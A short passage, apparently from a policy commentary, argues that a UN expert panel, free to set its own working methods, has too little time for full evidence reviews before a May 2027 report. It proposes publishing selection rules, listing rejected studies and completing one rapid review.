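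The UN panel has the most freedom to act. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments did not define the panel's working methods when they created it and left procedural decisions to its experts. If its next report is due in May 2027, an average full review begun in December 2026 would finish about ten months too late. The panel still has time to publish its selection rules, start a list of rejected studies and complete one rapid review. Full reviews for the 2028 report would need to start this winter.
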